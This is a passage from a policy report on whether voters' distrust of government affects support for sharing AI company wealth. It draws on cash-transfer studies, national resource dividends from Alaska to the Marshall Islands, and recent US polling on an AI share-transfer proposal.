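A universal payment can't go to the wrong household, but it spreads the money more thinly. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 300 are poor, and a budget of $100,000. Under a targeted plan, officials reach 80% of the poor and mistakenly pay 25% of the rest, in line with Hanna and Olken's estimates. Suppose also, using invented theft rates, that officials steal 20% of the targeted money, because nobody outside the office can check who is entitled to it, but only 5% of the universal money.

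| | Targeted payment | Universal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 415 | 1,000 |
| Poor households left out | 60 | 0 |
| Stolen | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Payment per household | $193 | $95 |
| Paid to households that aren't poor by mistake | $33,700 | $0 |
| Total leakage | $53,700 | $5,000 |
| Total that poor households receive | $46,300 | $28,500 |

The targeted plan loses more than half of its money to theft and mistakes, yet it still gives poor households as a group 62% more than the universal plan. Officials would have to steal about half of the targeted budget before the poor did better under the universal plan. Using the real data, Hanna and Olken similarly find that, for a fixed budget, even a badly targeted programme can do more good than a universal one, and that the best programme would pay only 18% or 19% of the population. Running the targeting costs only 0.8% of the budget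 in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

But that best programme would miss 58% of the intended recipients in Indonesia and 52% in Peru. Hanna and Olken's calculation includes how much each payment helps the family that gets it, but not the effect on a village when more than half of its poor families watch others collect money they had an equal claim to. If Cameron and Shah are right about crime and community life, the calculation overstates the benefits of narrow targeting.

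The comparison also depends on a fixed budget. Like Korpi and Palme, Hanna and Olken note that voters may support a larger budget if everyone gets a share. In the example, the universal plan would need $162,000 to match the targeted plan. A levy on AI companies wouldn't grow to that size just because more people benefited.

Theft from a targeted programme can also be reduced. Hanna and Olken describe an experiment in which Indonesia's government posted identification cards directly to families entitled to subsidised rice, who had previously had to rely on the village head's word. Families in those villages received 26% more subsidised rice, and the amount that went missing fell by between a third and 58%. A universal payment has this advantage by design, because every resident knows the amount and that she should get it.

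### Paying the right person

A government that promises everyone a payment has to pay each person exactly once. The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh tried to do this with smartcards. Pensioners and workers in the rural jobs scheme gave their fingerprints, and a bank agent in the village paid them after a match. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people.

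After two years, about half of the payments in the first areas still went out the old way. Even so, workers' earnings from the jobs scheme rose by about 24% while the government's spending on it didn't change, and leakage fell by around 40%. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that the time workers saved in collecting their wages was worth as much as the system cost. Recipients overwhelmingly preferred the cards.

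Not every state could copy this. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out that Andhra Pradesh was better run than most of its peers and put a lot of political effort into the project. A later study by the same three economists, in the poorer state of Jharkhand, found that compulsory fingerprint checks for food rations didn't reduce leakage at first, and that people who hadn't linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their rations. Technology that stops officials from stealing can also deny food to eligible people, such as an old woman whose fingertips are too worn to scan. Which effect is larger depends on how the state handles these failures.

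### Whether the payments build trust

A Tanzanian government pilot provided the most direct test of whether a payment changes trust. From 2010, it gave poor families cash on condition that their children went to school and clinics, and village committees managed the programme. It started in 40 villages chosen at random from 80. Evans, Holtemeyer and Kosec found in *Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government* that people in those villages trusted their local leaders more.

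Trust rose in elected leaders but not in appointed officials, according to CGIAR's *Journal article* (2019), a summary from an agricultural research network. People also thought the government was more honest and responsive, and the gains were largest in villages that had held more public meetings before the programme began. At a village meeting, people can easily find out who got the money and why. School and health committees in the pilot villages also kept more accessible records.

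Recipients reported being more willing to work on community projects, but they didn't take part more often and were no more likely to vote. This gap between answers and behaviour is a common weakness of studies that measure trust by asking about it. Recipients may also have felt it was polite, or prudent, to praise the people who ran the programme.

CGIAR's *Can conditional cash transfers boost trust within communities* (2022) reports that trust within villages rose during Tanzania's cash transfer pilot. Some governments fear that cash will erode the help that relatives and neighbours give one another, but this did not happen in the pilot. The trust that rose was in people the villagers knew, not in strangers. In Indonesia, the opposite happened after 2005. Better lists of recipients may explain the difference, since Tanzanian villagers helped decide who was poor, while Indonesian families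 were given a list.

The Tanzanian result somewhat supports Byrne's idea that an early dividend could close the trust gap. European evidence is less encouraging, since Mewes found that trust there didn't vary with total welfare spending. Payments probably raise trust more where the state had previously delivered very little and where people know the name of the official who delivered them.

### Cash or public services

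Distrust may also change what people want the state to provide. Keefer, Scartascini and Vlaicu (2020), in *Demand-Side Determinants of Public Spending Allocations*, asked 6,040 people in seven Latin American capitals to choose between pairs of policies on education and security. One choice was between a tax credit that families could spend on schooling and a tax rise to pay for public education. People who distrusted politicians or other people were more likely to choose the tax credit. Keefer and Scartascini estimate that people who doubted politicians' promises were about 7 percentage points less supportive of public investment in education, and the same was true of security.

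The options people were given weaken the result a little. Anyone who picked the tax credit also avoided a tax rise, so some may have objected to the tax and had no strong view about cash. In the same survey, people with little trust in others were about 8 points less supportive of tax-funded help for the poor. Distrustful people therefore want money in their own hands but are wary of paying for transfers to others. A universal payment funded by companies would give them money without requiring them to pay for anyone else's.

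Distrust didn't always make people short-sighted. Keefer and colleagues found that when both options were public services, political mistrust could shift people from current spending, such as hiring more staff, towards investment, such as training existing staff. One possible reason is that Latin American voters have seen politicians fill public offices with their supporters. Impatient people, by contrast, consistently preferred quick spending.

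The Inter-American Development Bank's *Can Voter Preferences Explain Why Governments Underinvest in Public Goods* describes an experiment within the survey in which some people learned that public investment brings a higher return. On average, they then wanted more of it, but the preferences of those who distrusted politicians shifted significantly less. Someone who expects the government to waste the money has little reason to care how much an honest government would earn with it. Advertising an AI fund's expected returns would probably also be less persuasive to people who distrust politicians.

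Ardanaz, Keefer and Hübscher found that people who distrust politicians doubt they will benefit when governments spend more after good economic news, and don't expect officials to spare them from cuts. They prefer spending that stays steady in good times and bad. A dividend that pays out a windfall by a fixed formula would suit them better than one that Congress decides on each year, as in the Sanders bill.

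### How much this says about AI wealth

The payments in these studies mattered far more to recipients than an AI dividend would to most Americans. In 2014 the average Bolsa Família payment was about US$85 a month, or around half of a recipient family's income. The Sanders dividend would give a family of four about $4,100 a year, roughly 5% of a typical American household's income. A Tanzanian farmer whose village leader delivers the cash has much more reason to think better of that leader than an American would have to think better of Congress.

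Many people in the poorest countries are used to payments that somebody else funds, as Americans would be if AI companies paid for a dividend. In that respect these countries are a closer match than rich ones. Hanna and Olken calculate that in 2010 low-income countries as a group received about 1.2 times as much aid as they raised in tax. But foreign donors usually demand audits and evaluations, and can stop the money if officials steal it. No outsider would have that power over a fund inside the US Treasury.

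The experiments in Indonesia, India and Tanzania also began after a government had decided to pay. They compare ways of running a programme, so they can't show whether distrustful voters would have adopted it, or kept it for thirty years. The Latin American record, which covers more than a quarter of a century, is better evidence on those questions, but its programmes cost a small share of GDP and paid mostly poor families. The Sanders payout of $350 billion would be a little over 1% of American GDP, about the same share that Brazil now spends on Bolsa Família. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost more than ten times as much as the payout, and no Latin American programme has come close to testing support for spending on that scale.

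## Windfalls already shared: Alaska, Norway, Iran and others

Alaska has sent its residents equal cheques from an oil fund since 1982, and people who propose AI funds often cite it. Other governments have distributed money from oil, mines and carbon taxes, mostly with worse results. Some of these cases cover decades, so they show what happens to payments when governments change and politicians find other uses for the money.

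### Alaska

Oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling leases in 1969, and the state spent the money on infrastructure and social programmes. As work began on a pipeline that would bring in much more, many officials wanted to keep part of the income out of ordinary budgets. In 1976 Alaskans voted by 75,588 to 38,518 to create the Permanent Fund in their constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into it, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. A public corporation with six trustees manages the fund. The legislature set it up in 1980, partly to keep politics out of the investments, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*.

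Distrust of politicians helped create Alaska's oil fund. The state chamber of commerce told voters the fund would make officials pause before "blindly authorizing expenditure" of public money. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the fund's two original goals as saving for the future and preventing wasteful spending of the oil money.

The legislature first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982, so everyone received the same $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today. A law then set a formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over the last five years, takes 21% of it, and divides half of the result among everyone who qualifies. If the fund earned $4.4 billion a year, or $22 billion over five years, the state would pay out $2.31 billion, which is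 nearly $3,700 for each of about 630,000 recipients.

Politicians first tried to reduce the dividend openly, by asking voters in September 1999 whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget. Reuters reported at the time that the Democratic governor and most of the Republican-controlled legislature backed the plan. Ballotpedia's *1999 ballot measures* records that 83% voted against it. The vote was advisory, but politicians respected it for 17 years.

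In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, the legislature approved an estimated $1.36 billion for dividends and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Alaskans received $1,022 each, roughly half of what they had expected. One serving and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects only the money going into the fund, so the dividend has to compete with other state programmes for funding every year, and the governor can veto it.

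Alaska's legislators have since abandoned the dividend formula, which they widely regard as unaffordable, according to Fortune (2025). The dividend was more than $3,200 in 2022, when oil prices were high, but only $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, according to the Juneau Independent. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 dividend as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. The formula would have paid about $3,650 and left the state with a $1.5 billion deficit. The Juneau Empire reported in 2024 that the size of the dividend had dominated every legislative session since 2016.

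Alaska's fund held $89.3 billion in April 2026. That is around $120,000 per resident, nearly six times as much as the Sanders fund would hold. Since 2018, state law has limited how much the legislature can take from the fund each year to roughly 5% of its average value, the same rate as in the Sanders bill. The legislature splits this money between services and dividends, and dividends now get only about a fifth, so Alaskans receive only $1,200 each.

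Support for the dividend grew after people began to receive it. Harstad (2017), in *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*, reports a poll of 1,004 voters conducted for the Economic Security Project, which advocates cash payments. In 1984, 48% of Alaskans agreed that the cheques were an important source of income for people in their community. By 2017, 79% did. The share who thought residents were entitled to equal shares of the earnings rose from 78% to 84%, and 74% thought that even millionaires should get the dividend. The Omidyar Network, one of the project's funders, highlights the largest change, a rise from 29% to 64% in the share who would rather raise state income taxes than end the dividend.

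Newer polls suggest that Alaskans are less willing to pay for the dividend than this implies. Americans for Prosperity Alaska's *Alaska Voter Opinion Survey Topline Results* (2025) asked 402 voters how the state should fund pensions if money ran short, and 55% opposed a smaller dividend while 68% opposed an income tax. Two months later, Katz-Brown's *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by 23 percentage points for a dividend of $1,000 or less and by 37 for an income tax. Americans for Prosperity campaigns against taxes and Katz-Brown's organisation, Data for Progress, is progressive, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result reflects the pollster's politics. But these polls asked about each option separately, whereas the 2017 poll asked people to choose between a tax and the dividend.

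Alaskans clearly prefer that oil companies pay, an option 61% supported in the Data for Progress poll. More Alaskans would spend an extra $100 million of state money on schools (54%) than on a larger dividend (38%). In 2021, members of AARP, which represents older Americans, favoured capping the dividend to protect services by a 15-point margin.

Alaskans' lack of trust in their state government hasn't turned them against the dividend. In the Americans for Prosperity poll, 62% were not confident that the state could run a new pension scheme without running up debts. Unlike the dividend, which arrives every autumn, a pension depends on the state keeping its commitments for decades.

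### Norway

Norway has a much larger fund but pays its citizens nothing directly. The money comes from the state's stakes in oil and gas fields and from taxes totaling 78% of companies' profits from them. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The central bank manages it under the finance ministry's rules and publishes all of the fund's investments.

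Under a rule Norway's parliament adopted in 2001, the government may spend, on average over time, only the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation. The estimate was 4% a year until 2017, when the government lowered it to 3%. The money goes into the national budget and pays for about a fifth of public spending. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian.

The spending rule isn't in the constitution, so a simple majority in parliament could abandon it. Norwegians therefore have to trust today's politicians to spend the returns sensibly and future politicians not to empty the fund. They are in a good position to do so, since about seven in ten say most people can be trusted, and trust in government is also high by international standards.

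The rule has survived political opposition. The Progress Party campaigned for years for the government to spend more of the oil money, and in 2013 it joined the government and took over the finance ministry. In 2017, its finance minister lowered the limit to 3%. The government exceeded that limit in 2020 to pay for its pandemic response, then returned to the rule.

Norway had an honest civil service and a tradition of broad agreement between parties before it found oil. Those could explain both the trust and the fund, so Norway's example doesn't by itself show that trust protects the fund. Well-managed oil money has also probably helped to keep trust high.

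### Iran

Iran is the largest case, and the one where people had least reason to trust the government. In 2010 the government decided to give people cash instead of selling fuel and bread far below their cost. On 19 December it raised energy prices to between 1.6 and nine times their previous level. It paid almost everyone, around 75 million people, 455,000 rials a month each, then worth about $45. This was more than a quarter of the median household income per person.

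Salehi-Isfahani (2014) argues that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad cared more about redistributing income than about efficiency or the budget. Trust was low. In 2005, only about one in ten Iranians told the World Values Survey that most people could be trusted, and in 2009 the government crushed large protests over Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election.

The government got round this by putting the money in people's bank accounts before prices rose, though they couldn't withdraw it until the day of the increase. Anyone with an account could see that the payment was real. People who distrusted the government still wanted their share. Brookings' *Iran*, a commentary from early 2011, describes a crowd in Tehran protesting about missing applications for the payment, a few blocks from an opposition demonstration.

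The payments worked at first. Poverty and inequality both fell, according to the Economic Research Forum (2017), although many economists had expected the higher prices to increase them. But the government paid out more than the higher prices brought in, and had to cover the gap with borrowing and money from its general budget. Sanctions then cut oil exports, the rial collapsed and prices soared. The law didn't tie the payment to prices, so inflation halved its value within five years, the Economic Research Forum (2018) found. By 2025 the original 455,000 rials was worth less than 50 cents on the open currency market.

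The government never had to ask anyone to approve this cut. Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such payments must be self-financing, and that the crisis left Iranians deeply distrustful of cash transfers and price reform. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices again and promised the proceeds to about 60 million people. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people.

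### Mongolia

Mongolia's payments grew out of the 2008 parliamentary election campaign, when the two main parties competed to promise every citizen a share of the country's mineral wealth, up to 1.5 million tugriks (about $1,060). (Brookings dates the promises to the 2009 presidential race, but a candidate from one of the parties placed his own party's promise in 2008.) Neither party had the money, since the largest mines weren't yet producing. Many people also distrusted the election, and when the losing side alleged fraud, a riot in the capital left five people dead.

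Mongolia's government filled its new Human Development Fund partly with advance payments from mining companies. The fund first paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks (about $92). It then paid 21,000 a month until 2012, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. A full year at that rate was about a sixth of the highest amount promised.

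Mongolia based the size of its payments on promises rather than revenue. Devpolicy Blog (2015) reports that the government at times paid out more than it collected from mining, though the payments did reduce poverty and inequality. After the 2012 election, the new government stopped them and brought back an older child benefit of 20,000 tugriks a month. According to Development Pathways, this benefit reached over 99% of children and cost 1.5% of GDP in 2014. It has proved more durable than the earlier payments. The government limited it to poorer children for a time under an IMF loan, then raised it fivefold during the pandemic.

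Mongolia also tried giving people shares, which makes it an unusually close precedent for the AI proposals. Each citizen was to get 1,072 shares in Tavan Tolgoi, a huge coal deposit, with a nominal value of a million tugriks. Before the 2012 election, the government let people choose between the shares and cash. More than half of the country took the cash, which cost the government about $1 billion, or a tenth of GDP, according to a press report carried by assa.mn. Some of them must have needed the money. But a share in an undeveloped mine is also worth little to people who doubt that a future government will let it pay out. In 2024 parliament tried again with a national wealth fund that includes savings accounts for citizens.

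### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation of about 42,000 people, began paying a national basic income on 26 November 2025. The first quarterly payment was $201.92 for every citizen living in the country, Johnson reports in *Marshall Islands abuzz over 'UBI'*. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States financed under a treaty between the two countries, so local taxpayers pay nothing. The social security office handles the payments. Standard international surveys of trust don't cover the islands, but people have been leaving. *Beyond Cash*, by Nematova and Ryu, reports that the population fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2021. The payment is partly meant to persuade people to stay.

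The Marshall Islands government promised $800 a year, according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*, but the second quarterly payment, in March 2026, was only about $160. The payment probably fell short because more people signed up while the funding stayed fixed. The trust fund provides $6.6 million a quarter, the Marianas Business Journal reports, and 33,119 people were enrolled in September 2025, which works out to about $199 each. A payment of $160 implies around 41,000 recipients. The World Bank is adding $1.6 million a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year to bring the payment back to about $200.

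The scheme needed outside help within six months, so it's too early to call it a success. It costs more than 8% of GDP, and the Lowy Institute warns that the government may face hard choices if the trust fund's returns falter. Less than five weeks after the first payment, the IMF (2025) listed replacing the basic income among its priorities for the country.

### Canada

In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a charge on fuel in provinces without a carbon price of their own, and it returned about 90% of the money to households as a rebate. The amount depended on the province and the size of the family, not on income. A family of four in Ontario got C$1,120 in 2024-25. Most families got back more than they paid in the charge itself. Canada is a fairly trusting country, where nearly half of people say that most others can be trusted.

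Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, interviewed Canadians in five rounds before, during and after the introduction of Canada's carbon tax rebate. They also ran a large survey in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax revenue in equal amounts per person. In both countries, few people knew about the rebate and many underestimated it. The forms of payment made the rebates less noticeable, since Canadians at first claimed theirs on their tax returns and the Swiss get a discount on their health insurance premiums. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

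Telling people how much they really received didn't solve the problem. When Mildenberger and colleagues did this with some respondents, support for the carbon tax rose modestly in Switzerland but may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's beliefs about the rebate depended more on their party than on a careful estimate of what they gained. Voters who distrusted the government that introduced the tax may have taken the figure as propaganda, or the question may have reminded them that they were paying.

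From July 2022 the government paid the rebate directly every quarter, which made it easier to notice. But drivers still saw the charge every time they filled up, and the Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, abolished the consumer charge from 1 April. Ending the rebate, which had left most households better off, did not stop his party winning the election a few days after the last payment in April.

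### Taiwan

Taiwan has handed out cash repeatedly without setting up a fund or promising to continue. The government paid every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over US$300) in 2025. The money comes from the ordinary budget, and politicians decide each time whether to pay, so each payment needs little trust in future governments. *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026) describes a bill for another NT$10,000 payment, which would cost NT$236 billion. *ITSA Newsletter* (Santens, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget includes a payment of the same size under the name "AI dividend". Both writers campaign for basic income.

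### What helped payments to last

| Case | Source of the money | Custodian | Payout rule | Amount | Trust at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil royalties | State corporation | Formula until 2016, then a yearly decision | $1,000 in 1982, $1,200 in 2026 | Voters wary of legislators | Fund grew; dividend fell to a third of the formula |
| Norway | Oil taxes and state-owned stakes | Central bank | Budget may use about 3% a year | No personal payment | Very high | Rule has held since 2001 |
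| Iran | Higher fuel and bread prices | Government | Same monthly sum, fixed in rials | About $45 a month in 2010 | Very low | Inflation halved it in five years |
| Mongolia | Mining income and advances | Government fund | Election promises | About $16 a month, 2010-12 | Low after the 2008 riot | Stopped in 2012 |
| Marshall Islands | Trust fund paid for by the US | Trust fund and social security office | Equal shares of a fixed sum | About $200 a quarter | Not measured | Fell to about $160, then topped up |
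| Canada | Charge on fuel | Federal government | About 90% of revenue, by province and family size | C$1,120 for an Ontario family in 2024-25 | Fairly high | Ended in April 2025 |
| Taiwan | General budget | Government | A new decision each time | NT$6,000 in 2023, NT$10,000 in 2025 | Not very high | More payments proposed |

Payments ran into trouble soonest where they exceeded their funding. Iran and Mongolia both promised an amount before they knew what they could afford. Alaska and Norway each built up a fund first and then spent from its returns. Alaska made its first deposit in 1977 and paid its first dividend in 1982. A fund of AI shares that paid large dividends in its first year would have no such reserve to draw on.

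Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its oil fund, which nobody has spent, but not the dividend formula. That formula was set by ordinary law, and politicians stopped following it once it became expensive. The Canadian province of Alberta set up an oil fund in the same year as Alaska but relied on ordinary law to protect it. Alberta stopped putting oil money in during the 1980s and spent most of the earnings. Its fund is now worth around C$30 billion, about a quarter as much as Alaska's, although Alberta has several times as many people and produces far more oil. Norway has managed without constitutional protection, but few countries have parties that agree as much.

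Alberta also paid no regular dividend, so fewer people had a reason to watch the fund. Jay Hammond, who was governor when Alaskans voted to create their fund, hoped the dividend would give people that reason, and the 1999 vote suggests it did. Recipients' objections have kept politicians from abolishing the dividend, but not from making smaller cuts every year since 2016. Iran's recipients had even less power, because inflation reduced their payment without any decision to vote on. Linking the payment to prices would have helped them, if the government had the money.

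People also have to notice a payment before they can defend it. The Canadian and Swiss rebates were easy to miss, while the costs were obvious, and the public in both countries did little to protect the rebates. Alaskans get a separate, named payment on a date announced in advance. But visibility isn't enough either, since Mongolians could see their monthly payments. Visibility also makes a payment attractive to politicians who want votes, so it works best with a rule that limits the amount.

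Oil companies funded the payments in Alaska, where most residents have never paid a state income tax. In Canada and Iran, recipients paid for their own transfers through higher prices. Governments that fund payments this way have to persuade people that they are getting back more than they lose. An AI levy would resemble Alaska's system only if people believed that the companies weren't passing on the cost.

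Equal shares are popular, as the Alaskan polls show, but we can't learn from these cases whether equal shares make payments last, because nearly every scheme paid equal amounts, including the ones that failed.

Trust doesn't explain which payments lasted. Iran and Mongolia started very large programmes despite low trust, and Canada's ended despite fairly high trust. Trust does seem to affect the form the money takes. Norwegians let the state keep their oil wealth and spend the returns on services, while most Mongolians wanted cash when offered a long-term stake.

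### Reasons for caution

Seven cases, or eight with Alberta, are too few to separate the effects of individual features. Alaska has a protected fund, visible cheques, equal shares and companies that pay, so it's impossible to tell which matters most. Norway lacks two of these features and has done better.

The sample is also biased towards success. As in the cash-transfer experiments, every government here had already decided to share the money. People write about Alaska because its dividend survived, and rarely about payments that a legislature debated but never adopted. Distrust may have done the most damage in those cases.

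Oil also differs from AI in ways that make sharing easier. Alaska's oil lies under state land, so residents could see themselves as its owners from the start, and an oil company can't move the oil to another country. AI companies own their models and could move some of their work abroad. Voters may still decide that the public has a claim on the profits, but unlike in Alaska, supporters would first have to win the argument for that claim.

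Most of the lasting examples cover few people and pay them little. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, and its dividend has never been enough to live on. Iran is the only large country to have paid most of its people a sum that was a big part of their income, but the payment lost half its value in five years.

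## Polls on sharing AI wealth

Most Americans tell pollsters that the public should share in AI wealth, but no more than one in five trust the federal government, which would collect or hold the money under nearly every plan. Either distrust matters less than the trust argument implies, or respondents aren't thinking about who would hold the money.

### What pollsters asked

The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the central idea of the Sanders bill on 18 and 19 June 2026, just as the senator introduced it. The question in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) described a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among a random half of the sample, who read that "a Senator" had proposed this, and 64% among the other half, who read that Bernie Sanders had. A five-point gap between groups of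 this size could just about be due to chance.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer when Sanders's name was left out. With his name included, support fell to 48% among Republicans and from 81% to 69% among people under 30. The drop among young people is odd because Sanders has many young admirers, and it is a reason to be cautious about results for the smaller groups.

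Earlier that month, Verasight showed 1,000 adults a list of six policies on AI, plus the option of doing nothing, and let them tick as many as they liked. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9% ticked a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans. It was the most popular answer, but its lead over free retraining (37.3%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) was within the margin of error. Only 8.7% ticked "do nothing". The 40% is consistent with the 69%, because people who didn't tick a policy don't necessarily oppose it.

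*65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* is a newsletter from Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls the public about how companies behave. In its poll, 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. The newsletter doesn't give the sample size or exact question, so it is weaker evidence than Verasight's polls. Independents were less supportive than Republicans in Just Capital's poll but 18 points more supportive than Republicans in Verasight's.

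Nearly every group in Just Capital's poll ranked a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits first. The youngest adults preferred ownership stakes, public funds, and spending on retraining and AI safety. This is surprising if distrust makes people prefer cash, since young Americans trust other people the least. Their preference may instead reflect an expectation that they will live long enough to collect from a fund.

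Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, has run some of the largest surveys on sharing AI wealth. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, describes one in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. It asked 12,000 Americans who should own robots and AI systems if these systems did almost all paid work. The most common answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. Trump voters were somewhat more favourable to private ownership than other voters, but more of them preferred broad sharing to it.

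### How many supporters distrust the government

Verasight didn't publish its results by trust in government, so its polls don't show directly whether distrustful people support the transfer. But if 17% of Americans trust the government and 69% support the transfer, at least 52% must support it without trusting the government, even if everyone who trusts the government is in favour. The table shows the same calculation for each party. Its figures are approximate because they combine Pew's trust data from September 2025 with Verasight's June 2026 results for the version of the question that didn't name Sanders.

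| Group | Trust the federal government | Support the share transfer | Minimum who support it without trusting the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17% | 69% | 52% |
| Democrats | 9% | 82% | 73% |
| Republicans | 26% | 59% | 33% |

At least three quarters of the supporters therefore trusted the government only some of the time or never. Democrats trusted it least and were the most enthusiastic, perhaps because they had a president of their own party in mind.

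Many Americans who distrust the government also want it to control AI in other ways. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet in Verasight's survey, 81% wanted the government to have the power to block a risky AI system. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, but few thought either party was better at handling AI.

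### When AI companies pay

People may accept a fund run by a government they distrust because they don't expect to pay for it. Sanders has made this argument, telling reporters that Americans couldn't lose money on the shares because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Fortune, 2026).

The polls fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. In July 2026, Data for Progress found that 59% of voters supported a tax on AI companies to fund a basic income. When Pew asked in 2020 about a federal basic income of $1,000 a month, without saying how it would be funded, 45% were in favour. The two polls had different samples, and AI became a much bigger worry in the six years between them. Zacher's survey is stronger evidence because the same people turned against programmes once they learned that everyone's taxes would rise.

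Verasight did not tell respondents that the transfer might cost them money. Many Americans own shares in these companies through their pensions, and the Sanders bill would halve those stakes. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned this, especially among people close to retirement. Support was already lowest among people over 65, at 62%.

In a poll reported by Gizmodo, people had to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep America ahead in AI. Nearly 60% chose help for workers, as did 50% of Trump voters. But the wording made the incentives sound bad, because it included the possibility that companies would profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

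### Whether a payment for everyone is more popular

The polls offer little evidence that distrustful people like a universal payment because nobody can claim it falsely. Data for Progress tested four uses for the same AI tax. Job training for displaced workers and a job creation programme each got 74% support, expanded unemployment insurance got 70%, and basic income, the only one that would pay everybody, got 59%.

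CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) found a similar order. CSAIP is an American group that works on polling and economic policy for AI. Blue Rose Research tested 79 policies for CSAIP by showing people a very short argument for and against each one and asking them to choose a side. Policies on jobs and training did clearly better than those on taxes, income support or ownership of AI companies.

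According to Ramamurti, Americans in Blue Rose's earlier survey also preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income, and many said that work gives people dignity and purpose. This preference has little to do with trust, because someone who thinks everybody needs a job may dislike a basic income even if they are sure no one would cheat on it.

People's desire for work matters less when a payment is small. That may be why the dividend narrowly ranked first in Verasight's poll, while basic income ranked last in Data for Progress's. Neither poll asked people to choose between the two.

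### Trust in AI companies

Americans may also support public ownership because they trust AI companies even less than the government. Verasight asked who people trusted more to decide whether an AI model was safe, and 30% chose the government while 14% chose Anthropic. But 56% said they didn't know enough to judge, and people who trust the government more on safety might not want it to manage $7 trillion.

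Answers to Verasight's other questions suggest that people are more suspicious of AI companies than hostile to them. Only 9% thought AI companies propose regulation mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do it mainly to benefit themselves. Asked whether AI companies do more good or harm, 27% said good and 37% said harm. Oil and gas companies did slightly worse, at 25% and 40%, and tobacco companies far worse, at 7% and 75%. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a June poll in which voters considered large technology companies a greater threat to the country than the government is.

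Suspicion of AI companies makes voluntary plans less likely to win public support. If OpenAI gave the public 5% of its shares, many people would ask what it wanted in return. The same suspicion helps any politician who proposes to take the shares. But this remains a guess, because no poll here measured whether the people who distrust AI companies most are the ones who support taking their shares.

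The closest test of whether trust affects support for sharing AI wealth is a survey about AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in every country. It was higher among people who saw AI as risky or knew more about it, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms made a significant difference.

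This suggests that people can want the state to act on AI whether or not they trust it. But respondents could agree that "AI requires regulation" without accepting any trade-off or choosing who would regulate. In a separate experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between detailed proposals. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred to put the government in charge rather than companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Neither of the study's two trust measures covers trust in strangers, so it can't show whether declining social trust matters.

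### What the questions leave out

Verasight asked about a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds better than one owned by the government. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in February 2025 about an investment fund "owned by the federal government of the United States". 36% were in favour, 37% were opposed and 27% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, support was 49%, 20 points lower than in Verasight's poll.

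The word "government" can't explain all of this gap. Napolitan's question didn't mention AI companies or say that anyone else would pay, so voters may have expected to fund it themselves. The pollsters asked just after Trump ordered officials to plan such a fund, when Democrats had a reason to oppose it. Voters also knew little about the subject, and only 10% answered correctly when asked what a sovereign wealth fund was.

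Verasight found 69% in favor of the transfer and 31% opposed, but gave people no way to say they were unsure. If 27% had said so, as in Napolitan's poll, and the rest had split in the same proportions, about 50% would have supported the transfer and 23% would have opposed it. That lead would still be large, but much less secure. In the actual poll, only 21% strongly supported the transfer, and nearly half of the sample supported it "somewhat".

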